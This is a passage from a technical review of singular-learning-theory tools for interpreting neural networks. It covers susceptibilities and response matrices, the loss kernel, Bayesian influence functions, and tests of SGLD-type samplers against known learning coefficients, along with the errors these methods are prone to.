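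Baker and colleagues compared the averaged per-token values with direct estimates for every head and dataset in their small transformer. The two had a correlation of 0.958, and the fitted line had a slope of 9.8. Theory predicts a slope of 10, because the direct estimates used a mixture that was only one-tenth new data. This is good evidence that the two calculations are consistent, though both could share an error in the sampling.

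The scale of the result depends on both the share of new data and the distance between the two distributions. A head may have a larger susceptibility to mathematics problems than to patents simply because mathematics problems are less like the training text. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into differences in magnitude between datasets.

### A component with one weight

Suppose the component has a single weight, displaced by $v$ from its trained value, and the average loss rises by $\frac12 v^2$. The loss on one particular token rises by $\frac12 k v^2$, so $k$ compares that token with the average. If the posterior for $v$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $v^2$ is $2\sigma^4$, and

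$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\tfrac12 v^2,\ \tfrac12 (k-1)\,v^2\bigr) = \frac{(1-k)\,\sigma^4}{2}$$

A token three times as sensitive as the average ($k=3$) has a susceptibility of $-\sigma^4$. A token with average sensitivity has zero susceptibility, and a token whose loss does not depend on the weight has a susceptibility of $+\sigma^4/2$.

If the token's loss is instead $\frac12 k v^2 + bv$, moving the weight one way lowers the loss and moving it the other way raises it. The susceptibility is the same as before for any $b$, because $v$ and $v^2$ are uncorrelated under a symmetric distribution.

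The slopes of individual tokens' losses contribute nothing to either susceptibility, which is a serious omission. At a minimum of the average loss, these slopes average to zero, but each one need not be zero. Raising a weight might improve predictions on French text and worsen predictions on code by the same amount, so the weight matters for both. For small moves, the slope also affects a token's loss more than the curvature does. At $v = 0.1$, a slope of 1 changes the loss by 0.1, while the curvature term with $k = 3$ changes it by only 0.015.

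The slopes do contribute if training has not reached a minimum. Suppose the average loss still has a small slope $c$, and localization is strong enough to keep the draws centred on the trained weight. The token's slope then adds about $-bc\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.01$, that is −0.0001, as large as the whole effect of $k = 3$. Real susceptibilities may therefore mix the two effects.

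### Expression and suppression

If damaging a head makes a token less likely, the head presumably helps to predict that token. The head's excess loss and the token's loss then rise together, so the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If damaging the head makes the token more likely, the head was lowering the token's probability, perhaps by promoting a different continuation. They call this "suppression", and the susceptibility is positive.

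They apply these labels after standardizing each head's values, which means subtracting the head's mean over the sampled tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. The reason is that the per-token susceptibility splits into two terms:

$$\chi_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \ell_{xy}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, L)$$

The second term is the same for every token, so subtracting the mean over the sample removes it. This also subtracts the average of the first term, so the result is the difference between a token's first term and the sample average.

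A positive value is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than the name implies. In the one-weight example, the token with $k = 0$ has a positive susceptibility although the component neither helps nor opposes it. The component opposes a token in the ordinary sense only if $k$ is negative, so that the token's loss falls as the weight moves away. The first covariance alone would distinguish these cases, since $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_C, \ell_{xy})$ is $k\sigma^4/2$ here and has the same sign as $k$. The zero point of the standardized values also depends on which texts the experimenter samples. In a preliminary check, Baker and colleagues found no simple connection with the suppression neurons that other researchers identify from direct effects on a model's output.

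### How the code keeps the other weights fixed

The excess loss $\phi_C$ requires every weight outside the component to keep its trained value. The formal definition enforces this with a Dirac delta, a mathematical device that discards all other weight settings. A sampler that moves all the weights would never land exactly on the trained values, so the code that Baker and colleagues describe uses two sets of draws. In one set only the component's weights move, and in the other all the weights do:

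$$\hat\chi = -\,\mathrm{avg}_C[\phi_C\,\Delta L] + \mathrm{avg}_C[\phi_C]\cdot \mathrm{avg}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L]$$

This is not a covariance under any single distribution, because a covariance would take all three averages over the same draws. It differs from the component-only covariance, with its minus sign, by the extra term

$$\mathrm{avg}_C[\phi_C]\,\bigl(\mathrm{avg}_{\text{all}}[\Delta L] - \mathrm{avg}_C[\Delta L]\bigr)$$

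The mixed formula is not a programming mistake. Under the formal definition, shifting the data changes how the component's weights are distributed, and it also changes how probable the trained values of all the other weights are. The extra term comes from the second change. (The definition also has a constant factor for each component, which the code leaves out and which standardizing would cancel.)

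Still, the extra term has little to do with what the component does. For a single token, $\mathrm{avg}_{\text{all}}[\ell_{xy} - L]$ is the same for every component. If the model predicts a token much worse when all its weights move, the term makes a positive contribution for that token in every head, in proportion to the head's average excess loss. This contribution could be large, since moving all the weights should disturb the predictions far more than moving one head's weights. Taking all three averages from the component-only draws, as in the one-weight example, would avoid the problem.

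### The response matrix

The susceptibilities for many tokens and components form the response matrix, which has a row for each token in its context and a column for each component. Suppose a network has three heads, and a token that completes a repeated phrase has susceptibilities of −2, −1 and 1 in them, while a closing bracket has 0, −1 and −2. A closing bracket inside a repeated phrase might then have roughly the sum, −2, −2 and −1. If every other row is also a linear combination of the first two, the matrix has rank two, even with a million rows.

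The singular value decomposition finds such combinations from the matrix alone. It splits the matrix into pairs, each with one set of weights over tokens and one over components, and a singular value that measures how strongly the two are connected. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call the token weights a principal data pattern and the component weights a principal structure. To first order, shifting the training data along one of these patterns moves the expected excess losses only along its partner structure. Wang and Murfet also invert this relation to choose training data that should strengthen or weaken a given structure.

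Baker and colleagues interpret the pairs as the model's internal organisation and call the procedure structural inference, but the method limits what the pairs can show. The rank cannot exceed the number of components, so a layer with eight heads has at most eight pairs, however many patterns it handles. The decomposition also makes the pairs perpendicular, which real responses need not be. The two responses in the three-head example are not perpendicular, so at least one of the two vectors returned by the decomposition would be a blend of the repeated-phrase response and the bracket response.

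### Modes in the data

The proposed explanation for the matrix's low rank starts from the text. The true probabilities $q(y \mid x)$ form a table with a row for every context and a column for every possible next token, and the singular value decomposition of this table gives patterns called modes. *Towards Spectroscopy* works through a simple case in which a capitalised word or a line break can follow a full stop. One mode is the average of the two continuations and the other is the contrast between them. Contexts that almost always lead to a line break have a large weight on the contrast mode, but ambiguous contexts do not.

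Each token in its context then has a propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ for every pair of a context pattern $\alpha$ and a continuation pattern $\beta$. The propensities depend only on the data. The component's response to a pair, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$, is minus the covariance of $\phi_C$ with the part of the model's loss that lies along that pair. Since covariances are linear, the per-token susceptibility is a weighted sum:

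$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi$$

Here $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average over the training distribution zero. Apart from this constant, the response matrix is the product of a matrix of propensities and a matrix of the model's responses. If two tokens follow their contexts "for similar reasons", as *Towards Spectroscopy* puts it, they have similar propensities and should have similar rows in the response matrix.

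The algebra is correct, but it does not imply low rank. The mode pairs form a complete basis, so one can write any function of context and next token as a sum over them, just as one could with a randomly chosen basis. Low rank requires a further condition, such as the model responding strongly to only a few modes. This is plausible if networks develop specialised parts for the strongest regularities in their training text, but it is a hypothesis about training.

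No one can check it directly on natural language either, because the true probabilities are unknown. *Towards Spectroscopy* acknowledges this and only hypothesises that clusters of similar rows correspond to dominant modes. Inferring reasons from rows is even weaker, because two tokens may have similar rows when the model does not respond to the mode that separates them, or when different mixtures of modes happen to produce the same few numbers.

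For whole datasets, the factorization in Baker and colleagues also assumes that the shift changes which tokens follow each context but not how often each context occurs. Replacing web text with code changes both. The per-token equation does not need this assumption.

Low rank can also arise from the measurement. The part of the code's extra term that uses the all-weights draws multiplies one fixed list of token values by one number per head, so it adds a rank-one pattern to the matrix whether or not the heads form a circuit. Before looking for clusters, *Towards Spectroscopy* standardizes each column and then subtracts each row's mean, which removes any pattern that all the heads share equally. This makes the clusters less vulnerable to such an artefact, but it also discards any real response that the heads share in this way.

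### Covariances between pairs of inputs

Two related methods replace the component's excess loss with the loss on a second input. They normally let all the weights vary, so they can show that the model treats two inputs alike, but not which component is responsible.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) measure the similarity of two inputs by the covariance of their losses. They prove that this covariance is zero if the inputs belong to tasks that rely on separate sets of weights, because the localized posterior then splits into independent parts. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, and covariances within a task were much larger. This fits the theorem, but they did not establish that the network uses separate weights for the two tasks,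 and they doubt that trained networks usually divide their weights so neatly. Zero covariance would not prove that the weights are separate either, since losses of $bv$ and $\frac12 kv^2$ both depend on the weight $v$ but have zero covariance under a symmetric posterior. Two inputs whose losses have slopes $b$ and $b'$ in $v$ have a covariance of $bb'\sigma^2$, so the loss kernel detects the linear effects that susceptibilities miss. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, it grouped dogs, birds, insects and musical instruments in a way that resembled a standard dictionary hierarchy. Adam and colleagues describe its findings as correlational rather than causal and recommend it for generating hypotheses.

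Bayesian influence functions use almost the same formula to estimate how a training example affects a prediction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence as the derivative of the expected loss on a test input with respect to the weight of a training example, which equals minus the covariance of the two losses. Baker and colleagues note that this is a susceptibility with a different observable. The classical version inverts the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is impossible when the minimum is degenerate. Kreer and colleagues tested their method's predictions by retraining an image classifier on many random subsets of its data, and the method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical version. This is direct evidence that covariances under a localized posterior can predict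 the results of retraining, at least for a small image model. When they fine-tuned the language model Pythia-14M on different subsets, their method did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the greater difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior.

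## Tests of samplers where the true answer is known

LLC estimates and susceptibilities are both averages over draws from a localized posterior, so errors in the draws affect every claim about a head. The true values are unknown for language models, but mathematicians have worked out the exact LLC for some artificial networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses such networks to compare five samplers, and is the most thorough test so far.

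### How SGLD draws weight settings

SGLD starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and repeats one update:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Bigl(n\beta\, g_t + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\Bigr) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a minibatch, a small random sample of the data. The first term moves the weights downhill, and a larger $n\beta$ makes this push stronger. The second term pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The last term adds random noise, where $\xi_t$ is a vector of standard normal numbers drawn afresh at each step. Without the noise, this would be ordinary gradient descent and the weights would settle at a minimum.

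At first the loss climbs from its value at $w^*$. The experimenter discards this stretch, called the burn-in, and averages the loss over the remaining steps, usually in several independent chains. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. They set $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.00005$, with 1,024 examples per minibatch. They chose $n\beta$ and $\epsilon$ from a sweep, and the burn-in by looking at plots of the loss along the chains.

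The step size $\epsilon$ involves a compromise. In a direction with curvature $\mu$, the total pull towards the centre has strength $h = n\beta\mu + \gamma$, and the draws should have variance $1/h$. With exact gradients, SGLD gives them a variance of

$$\frac{1}{h\,(1 - \epsilon h/4)}$$

which is 2.6% too large at $\epsilon h = 0.1$ and twice the correct value at $\epsilon h = 2$. At $\epsilon h = 4$ or more, the weights overshoot further at every step and the run fails. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size for the whole component. But the chain takes about $2/(\epsilon h)$ steps to forget where it started, so a step size small enough for the steep directions can be far too small for the flat ones.

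With Carroll and colleagues' settings, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would need about four million steps to reach its posterior distribution. That posterior has a standard deviation of 10, but 4,000 steps of noise produce a spread of only about 0.45. In such directions, how far the weights move depends on the length of the run and hardly at all on $\gamma$. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that understanding what region a chain effectively covers is central to explaining why these samplers work at all.

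*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) separates sampling errors from the choice of settings such as the temperature, which changes the quantity being estimated. The sampling errors come from finite steps, minibatch gradients, burn-in and incomplete mixing.

### A separate step size for each weight

RMSProp preconditioning is a way to avoid the compromise. The sampler keeps a running average $v_i$ of the squared loss gradient for each weight $i$ and sets that weight's step size to

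$$\epsilon_i = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_i} + a}$$

where $a$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $a$ is negligible, a weight with a typical gradient of 0.001 takes steps 100 times as large as a weight with a typical gradient of 0.1. The sampler uses $\epsilon_i$ in the noise term too. As *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) explains, this enlarges both the steps and the noise in flat directions, which helps the sampler to explore them.

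Step sizes that differ between weights leave the target distribution unchanged if they stay fixed. Here they depend on the chain's current position, so the update needs a correction term. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) included this term in the original algorithm in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*. It requires second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of compute, and the version that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested leaves it out.

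### Why the convergence proofs do not apply

Existing theorems show that SGLD samples from the right distribution if the steps are small and the run is long, but they assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from some point. A parabola satisfies this condition, but the loss $w^4$ does not, because its gradient grows with the cube of the distance.

Suppose $\epsilon n\beta = 0.1$ and ignore the noise and localization. Each step then changes $w$ to $w - 0.2w^3$. Starting from 3, the weight goes to −2.4 and then to about 0.4. Starting from 5, it diverges, going to −20, 1,580, and then about −790 million. A smaller step size means that the weight diverges only from values further from 0, but the noise is unbounded, so a chain that runs long enough will eventually reach such a value.

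Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that this problem affects deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. Each term in the output of an $N$-layer network contains a product of $N$ weights, so the squared error is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. Its gradient has degree $2N-1$, and the condition holds only if $N = 1$. They also cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues that the full-data version of the algorithm diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

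These results concern the whole weight space, and a short chain near the trained weights may never encounter the problems they describe. But no theorem guarantees that such a chain gives the right local average. Watanabe's results don't provide this guarantee, since they describe the exact posterior on a bounded region, whereas the Gaussian localization term permits weights of any size. Whether local sampling works is therefore an empirical question for now.

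### Networks with known coefficients

A deep linear network computes the same function as a single matrix, but its loss landscape is complicated. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, and if the matrices have less than full rank, the weights can vary in further ways without affecting the output. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Her paper *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) also covers networks whose layers add constants.

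The formula gives the smallest coefficient among all the weight settings that compute the correct function, so a particular setting may have a larger one. For example, suppose a network has two layers, each a 2×2 matrix, and should map every input to zero. The network has eight weights, so a nondegenerate minimum would have a coefficient of 4.

If the first matrix is the identity and the second is zero, all four entries of the second must stay at zero, while the first can change freely. These four constraints give a coefficient of 2. If both matrices are zero, there are nearby solutions in which each matrix has rank one and the second maps every output of the first to zero. These solutions satisfy only three independent constraints and take up most of the nearby low-loss volume when the permitted loss is small, so the coefficient is 1.5. Aoyagi's formula gives 1.5 for this function, which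 is correct when both matrices are zero but too low when the first is the identity.

To construct "special" settings, where the coefficient takes its minimum value, Hitchcock and Hoogland give every layer the same matrix, with $r$ ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They then multiply each layer on both sides by random invertible matrices that cancel between neighbouring layers. This changes the function the network computes but not the coefficient. For "generic" settings, they choose the ranks of the layers at random and rely on *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024), which relates the geometry around a setting to the ranks of the products of its consecutive layers. Calculating the coefficient then requires listing all the maximal rank patterns that are possible near the setting. The list grows so quickly that the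 generic tests stop at networks with about 10,000 parameters, whereas the special ones go up to about 100 million.

### The first tests

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, had already compared SGLD estimates with theoretical values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and concluded that the estimates were accurate. However, they initialized the networks randomly and reduced the rank of some layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that for parameters chosen this way, the theoretical value is guaranteed only to be a lower bound on the true value, so an estimate that matched it could still have been too low. The first version of their own benchmark generated networks in the same way, and the revised version corrects this.

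Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that computes gradients on all the data and accepts or rejects each step to correct the error from finite steps. The network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. Furman and Lau report a comparison with the same setup in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), so it shouldn't count as a replication. They acknowledge that using minibatches removes the theoretical guarantee that the estimate is unbiased.

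The agreement between the two samplers suggests that using minibatches and omitting the accept-or-reject step did little harm in this small network, but it does not show that the estimates were correct. Both samplers started from the same weights and used the same step size of 0.00001, so if one failed to reach distant parts of the posterior, the other may have too.

### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD and four alternatives. RMSPropSGLD uses the preconditioning described above, and AdamSGLD adds a running average of the gradient itself. SGHMC gives the weights a velocity, which friction gradually reduces, so they can keep moving through flat regions. SGNHT does the same but adjusts the friction during the run.

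The tests at the special points used networks of four sizes, with roughly 100,000, one million, ten million and 100 million parameters, and 100 randomly generated learning problems for each size. Every run had 50,000 steps, and only the last 5,000 counted. The dataset had a million examples, the minibatches had 500, and $\gamma$ was 1. $\beta$ was $1/\log n$, the value recommended in the theory, which makes $n\beta$ about 72,000.

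The main measure is the relative error $(\hat\lambda - \lambda)/\lambda$, averaged over networks. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD kept this error small over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, and their estimates varied less between networks. For plain SGLD, step sizes large enough to bring the average error close to zero also caused a significant share of runs to fail with numerical errors. The comparison of average error with spread excludes every setting at which 10% or more of the runs failed, because a sampler that fails so often is hard to use even if its surviving estimates are correct on average.

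The adaptive samplers had a clear advantage at one million and ten million parameters. At 100 million they were still the best, but by a smaller margin than at ten million, and at 100,000 the results were mixed. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the best sampler may depend on the size of the problem.

Many experiments on language models need only the order of the estimates, for example to say that one head is more complex than another. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore also measured the share of network pairs that each sampler put in the right order. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Both began to rank pairs correctly at step sizes too small to give accurate values, so estimates that are too low can still be useful for ranking.

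This is encouraging, but these networks are probably easier to rank than attention heads. The networks within a size class differ in depth, width and rank, so many pairs must have very different coefficients. The heads of one transformer usually have the same number of weights, and their coefficients may differ much less.

The adaptive samplers also fail differently when the step size is too large. RMSPropSGLD produces big spikes in the loss and estimates that are orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, and its loss curves may look normal. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because an obvious failure is easier to catch when you don't know the right answer.

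### Different errors at different points

The comparison of special and generic points is less favourable to the adaptive samplers. For this test, Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each sampler the step size that made it most accurate on average, which is possible only when the true answer is known.

| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Estimates too low, with a large spread | Accurate, close to SGHMC and SGNHT |
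| RMSPropSGLD | At most slightly too high | Consistently too high, with a small spread |
| AdamSGLD | At most slightly too high | Consistently too high, with a small spread |
| SGHMC | Accurate, with a larger spread | Accurate, with a smaller spread |
| SGNHT | Accurate, with a larger spread | Accurate, with a smaller spread |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks. The adaptive samplers did better in larger networks, but they were compared only at special points, because nobody has been able to test generic points at that size. The evidence for RMSPropSGLD therefore comes mostly from the most degenerate settings. Generic points may be more relevant if Vaintrob is right that exact singularities rarely persist in trained networks.

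Slow exploration could explain why SGLD's estimates are too low at special points. Suppose ten weights, all trained to zero, affect the output only through their product. The loss is the square of that product, and at $n\beta = 72{,}000$ it starts to affect the sampling only once the weights reach about 0.57 in size. To drift that far in 50,000 steps, SGLD would need a step size of about 0.0000065, but at that step size any direction with a curvature above about 8.5 is unstable. With inputs drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, as in the first version of the benchmark, even a one-layer network has a curvature of about 67. SGLD then has to take smaller steps, so the ten weights stay in the region where the loss is almost zero. This fits the finding that larger steps did not improve the estimates much and caused more failures.

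Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. The missing correction term is an obvious possible cause. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, show that adaptive samplers without it can have a substantial bias even with tiny steps and exact gradients. A sampler that takes larger steps in some region leaves it sooner and spends too little time there. Preconditioned samplers take their largest steps where the gradient is small, so they spend too little time near the minimum and the average loss is too high.

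For a single parabolic direction, if the step size is inversely proportional to the current gradient, the density of the draws gains a factor of $|w|$ and the direction contributes 1 to the estimate instead of 1/2. The error should be smaller in real samplers, because they average squared gradients over many steps and minibatch noise keeps the average from falling to zero. But the same calculation for $w^4$ also gives 1, when the true coefficient is 1/4, so if this explanation is right, the relative error should be larger at degenerate points. The benchmark results show the opposite. Slow exploration might cancel the bias at those points, but no one has tested this.

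Using the same sampler for every component does not guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose two components have the same true coefficient, but one sits at a special point and the other at a generic one. SGLD would tend to underestimate the coefficient at the special point and get the one at the generic point about right, while RMSPropSGLD would get the first about right and overestimate the second. Either sampler would make the component at the generic point look more complex. A component that moved from one kind of point to the other during training could also appear to change in complexity more than it did.

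### From linear networks to attention heads

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a four-layer, attention-only language transformer with eight heads per layer. They estimated the weight-refined LLC of the second head in the third layer at checkpoints throughout training, using four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves across step sizes than SGLD and had fewer spikes in its loss. It failed outright when the step size was too large, whereas they warn that plain SGLD might return plausible but wrong values. The head's true coefficient is unknown, so these results are evidence that RMSPropSGLD is stable but not that it is accurate, since a sampler that overestimated by the same amount at every step size would give equally consistent curves.

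Linear networks share one kind of degeneracy with attention heads. A head's query and key matrices affect its attention only through their product, and the matrices that read and write the information it moves also act only through their product. This leaves 2,048 free directions among the roughly 33,000 weights of one tested head. But networks with nonlinear units have other kinds of degeneracy, such as neurons that never activate or pairs of neurons that respond to the same inputs. Hitchcock and Hoogland list several of these and call for benchmarks that include them. Exact answers are harder to get for nonlinear networks. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for three-layer networks.

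The benchmark also uses a much lower temperature than most experiments on attention heads. Wang and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, and the benchmark's value is about 2,400 times as large. A high $n\beta$ suits estimating the exact coefficient, but the differences between heads may come mostly from directions that count as partly constrained at $n\beta = 30$. Testing the sampler for those experiments would require comparing its average loss with the true average at the same temperature. The benchmark's chains also start at an exact minimum, which a language model is not guaranteed to reach in training.

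The linear-network tests let all the weights move, which makes them a different problem from estimating one component. Freezing all but one layer of a deep linear network makes the output linear in the remaining weights and the loss quadratic. The coefficient is then half the product of the rank of everything before the layer and the rank of everything after it. With ranks of 3 and 2, six directions are constrained and the coefficient is 3. This loss lacks the higher-degree terms that invalidate the convergence proofs, so success on the whole network is little evidence that a sampler would work here. Success here would also be little evidence that it would work on an attention head, whose loss is not quadratic. A more relevant test would free a few layers of a linear network and hold the others fixed, but Hitchcock and Hoogland's only single-component test was on the transformer head.

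## Sources of error where the true answer is unknown

For a linear network, an experimenter can measure the error in an estimate by comparing it with a formula. No such formula exists for an attention head, so the experimenter has to look for signs of error, which some errors don't produce. Simple loss functions show how large the main errors can be.

### Trained weights that are not at a minimum

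The estimator subtracts the loss at the trained weights, so it can go negative if they are not at a minimum. In the earlier example of this, with the loss $\frac12(u-b)^2$ and the trained weight at $u = 0$, the estimate was only slightly negative, but the error grows with the square of the distance $b$. With $b = 0.2$, $n\beta = 100$ and $\gamma = 1$, the posterior is a Gaussian centred at 0.198 with variance 1/101. The draws gather around the true minimum and have an average loss of 0.00495, while the loss at the trained weight is 0.02. The estimate is therefore

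$$\hat\lambda = 100 \times (0.00495 - 0.02) \approx -1.5$$

although the true coefficient is 1/2. The curvature contributes 0.495 and the distance from the minimum contributes −2. When $\gamma$ is small compared with $n\beta$, this second part is about $-n\beta\, b^2/2$, so it gets worse as $n\beta$ rises. At $n\beta = 1{,}000$ the estimate is −19.5. Raising $n\beta$ normally brings an estimate closer to the exact coefficient, but here it does the opposite.

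A positive estimate can also be wrong, and the error is harder to notice than in a negative one. With $b = 0.05$, the same calculation gives 0.37, which could be mistaken for the estimate for a slightly degenerate direction. In a component with thousands of weights, a total of several hundred can easily hide the negative contributions from unfinished directions.

Yingjia Cai's *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* shows how large the problem can be in real networks. Cai trained five small classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and computed the estimate after every epoch (one pass through the training data) at $n\beta = 10{,}000$. It averaged −15,513 before training and −3,161 after one epoch, became positive at epoch 9, and reached 373 at epoch 100. Growing complexity could produce this rise, but so could a network simply getting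 closer to a minimum.

Choosing a different baseline does not solve the problem, because the choice determines whether the estimate rises or falls. With the same average losses, Cai's estimate rises from 253 at epoch 40 to 373 at epoch 100 if the baseline is the checkpoint's own loss. It falls from 117 to 91 if the baseline is the lowest loss among the draws, and from 503 to 91 if it is the lowest loss among the final checkpoint's draws. The KL loss that Ji and colleagues use needs no such baseline, but it does not measure whether the predictions are right.

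### Minibatch noise

One can avoid the baseline altogether by using the spread of the losses instead of their average. If the volume law holds where the draws lie, their extra loss has a mean of $\lambda/n\beta$ and a variance of $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$. This gives a second estimator, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019:

$$\hat\lambda_V = (n\beta)^2\, \mathrm{Var}[L(w)]$$

Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so this estimator does not require the loss at the minimum. In the example with $b = 0.2$, it gives 0.49 instead of −1.5.

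The variance-based estimator is sensitive to noise because experimenters usually measure the loss on minibatches. The random choice of examples adds variance, which the formula multiplies by $(n\beta)^2$. At $n\beta = 10{,}000$, measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.00025 adds 6.25 to the estimate. The average-based estimator is less sensitive because noise in the individual draws mostly cancels, but an error in the baseline $L(w^*)$ affects every draw equally and does not cancel. A baseline error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.3 at $n\beta = 30$ and by 720 at $n\beta = 72{,}000$.

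Cai's remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. At each of $M$ retained draws, the experimenter computes the loss on $N$ fresh minibatches. Let $\bar L_m$ be the mean of these $N$ losses at draw $m$, $s_m^2$ their sample variance, and $S^2(\bar L)$ the sample variance of the means across draws. The corrected estimator is

$$\hat\Lambda = (n\beta)^2 \left( S^2(\bar L) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{s_m^2}{N} \right)$$

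The weights do not change while the experimenter computes the $N$ losses for one draw, so any variation among those losses is noise. Cai proves that the correction is right on average for the particular path the chain took, provided the minibatches used for measuring do not affect the chain's movements. The proof does not require the chain to have converged.

Cai tested it on the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$, which both have a true coefficient of 0.5. Cai added an unknown constant and artificial noise to the losses, but the chains used exact gradients.

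| Estimator | $u^2$ | $u^2v^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true minimum known | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss, lowest measured loss as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The lowest of tens of thousands of noisy measurements is low mostly because of noise, which explains the values of 11. The corrected values are close to those expected at these settings. For $u^2$, the finite steps alone raise the expected value to 0.554, and for $u^2v^2$ the exact value at this temperature and localization is 0.425. These runs used 64 minibatches per draw. With two, the estimate for $u^2v^2$ was 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.2, partly because Cai replaced negative results with zero.

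In the MNIST networks, with 512 minibatches of 64 images per draw, noise made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. Because this share changes during training, the noise also distorts the trend. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. The same reversal occurred in all five networks, whose corrected estimates reached their lowest points between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%.

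The meaning of the late rise is less clear. The variance formula needs no baseline, but it still responds to slopes. If the loss is a straight line with slope $g$, the average-based estimate is $-(n\beta)^2 g^2/\gamma$ and the variance-based estimate is $+(n\beta)^2 g^2/\gamma$. With $n\beta = \gamma = 100$ and $g = 0.1$, they are −1 and +1, although the loss has no curvature. To check for this effect, Cai subtracted the part of each loss that the gradient at the checkpoint predicts. The late change then averaged −65 instead of +48, and was positive in only two of the five networks. Cai therefore interprets the rise as a feature of the measurement at a particular scale, and does not claim that it reflects curvature or the exact coefficient. The experiments also cover only one small architecture.

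The correction does not remove the effect of minibatch noise on the chain's movements either. The ratio of this noise's variance to the variance of the noise SGLD adds on purpose is $\epsilon (n\beta)^2\sigma^2/4$, where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the minibatch gradient. For $\epsilon = 0.00005$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the ratio is about 0.0001 at $n\beta = 30$ and about 650 at $n\beta = 72{,}000$. Runs at a high inverse temperature therefore need much smaller steps or much larger minibatches.

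### Localization strength and step size

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. These networks often fit their training examples long before they start to generalise, which is called grokking. To test the estimator, the researchers kept the trained network the same and changed only $\gamma$ and the SGLD step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude and had a log-linear relation with $\gamma$ at each of several step sizes. The researchers attribute this to the sampler being able to reach a larger volume of weight settings when $\gamma$ is small.

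According to the curvature formula, the estimate also depends strongly on $\gamma$, because a direction counts as constrained only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/n\beta$. Suppose $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma$ rises from 1 to 100. The contribution of a direction with curvature 1 falls from 0.48 to 0.12, and that of a direction with curvature 0.01 falls from 0.12 to 0.0015. If one head has ten directions with curvature 1 and another has 100 with curvature 0.01, their estimates at $\gamma = 1$ are 4.8 and 11.5, so the second head looks more complex. At $\gamma = 100$ the estimates are 1.2 and 0.15, so the first head looks more complex, even with a perfect sampler.

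Cai's MNIST networks show a similar effect during training. Cai repeated the measurement at four localization widths, across which $\gamma$ varied by a factor of 64. At epoch 1 the corrected estimate was about 1,200 with both the tightest and the loosest localization. By epoch 40 it had fallen 18-fold, to 65, with the tightest, but only 1.5-fold, to 840, with the loosest.

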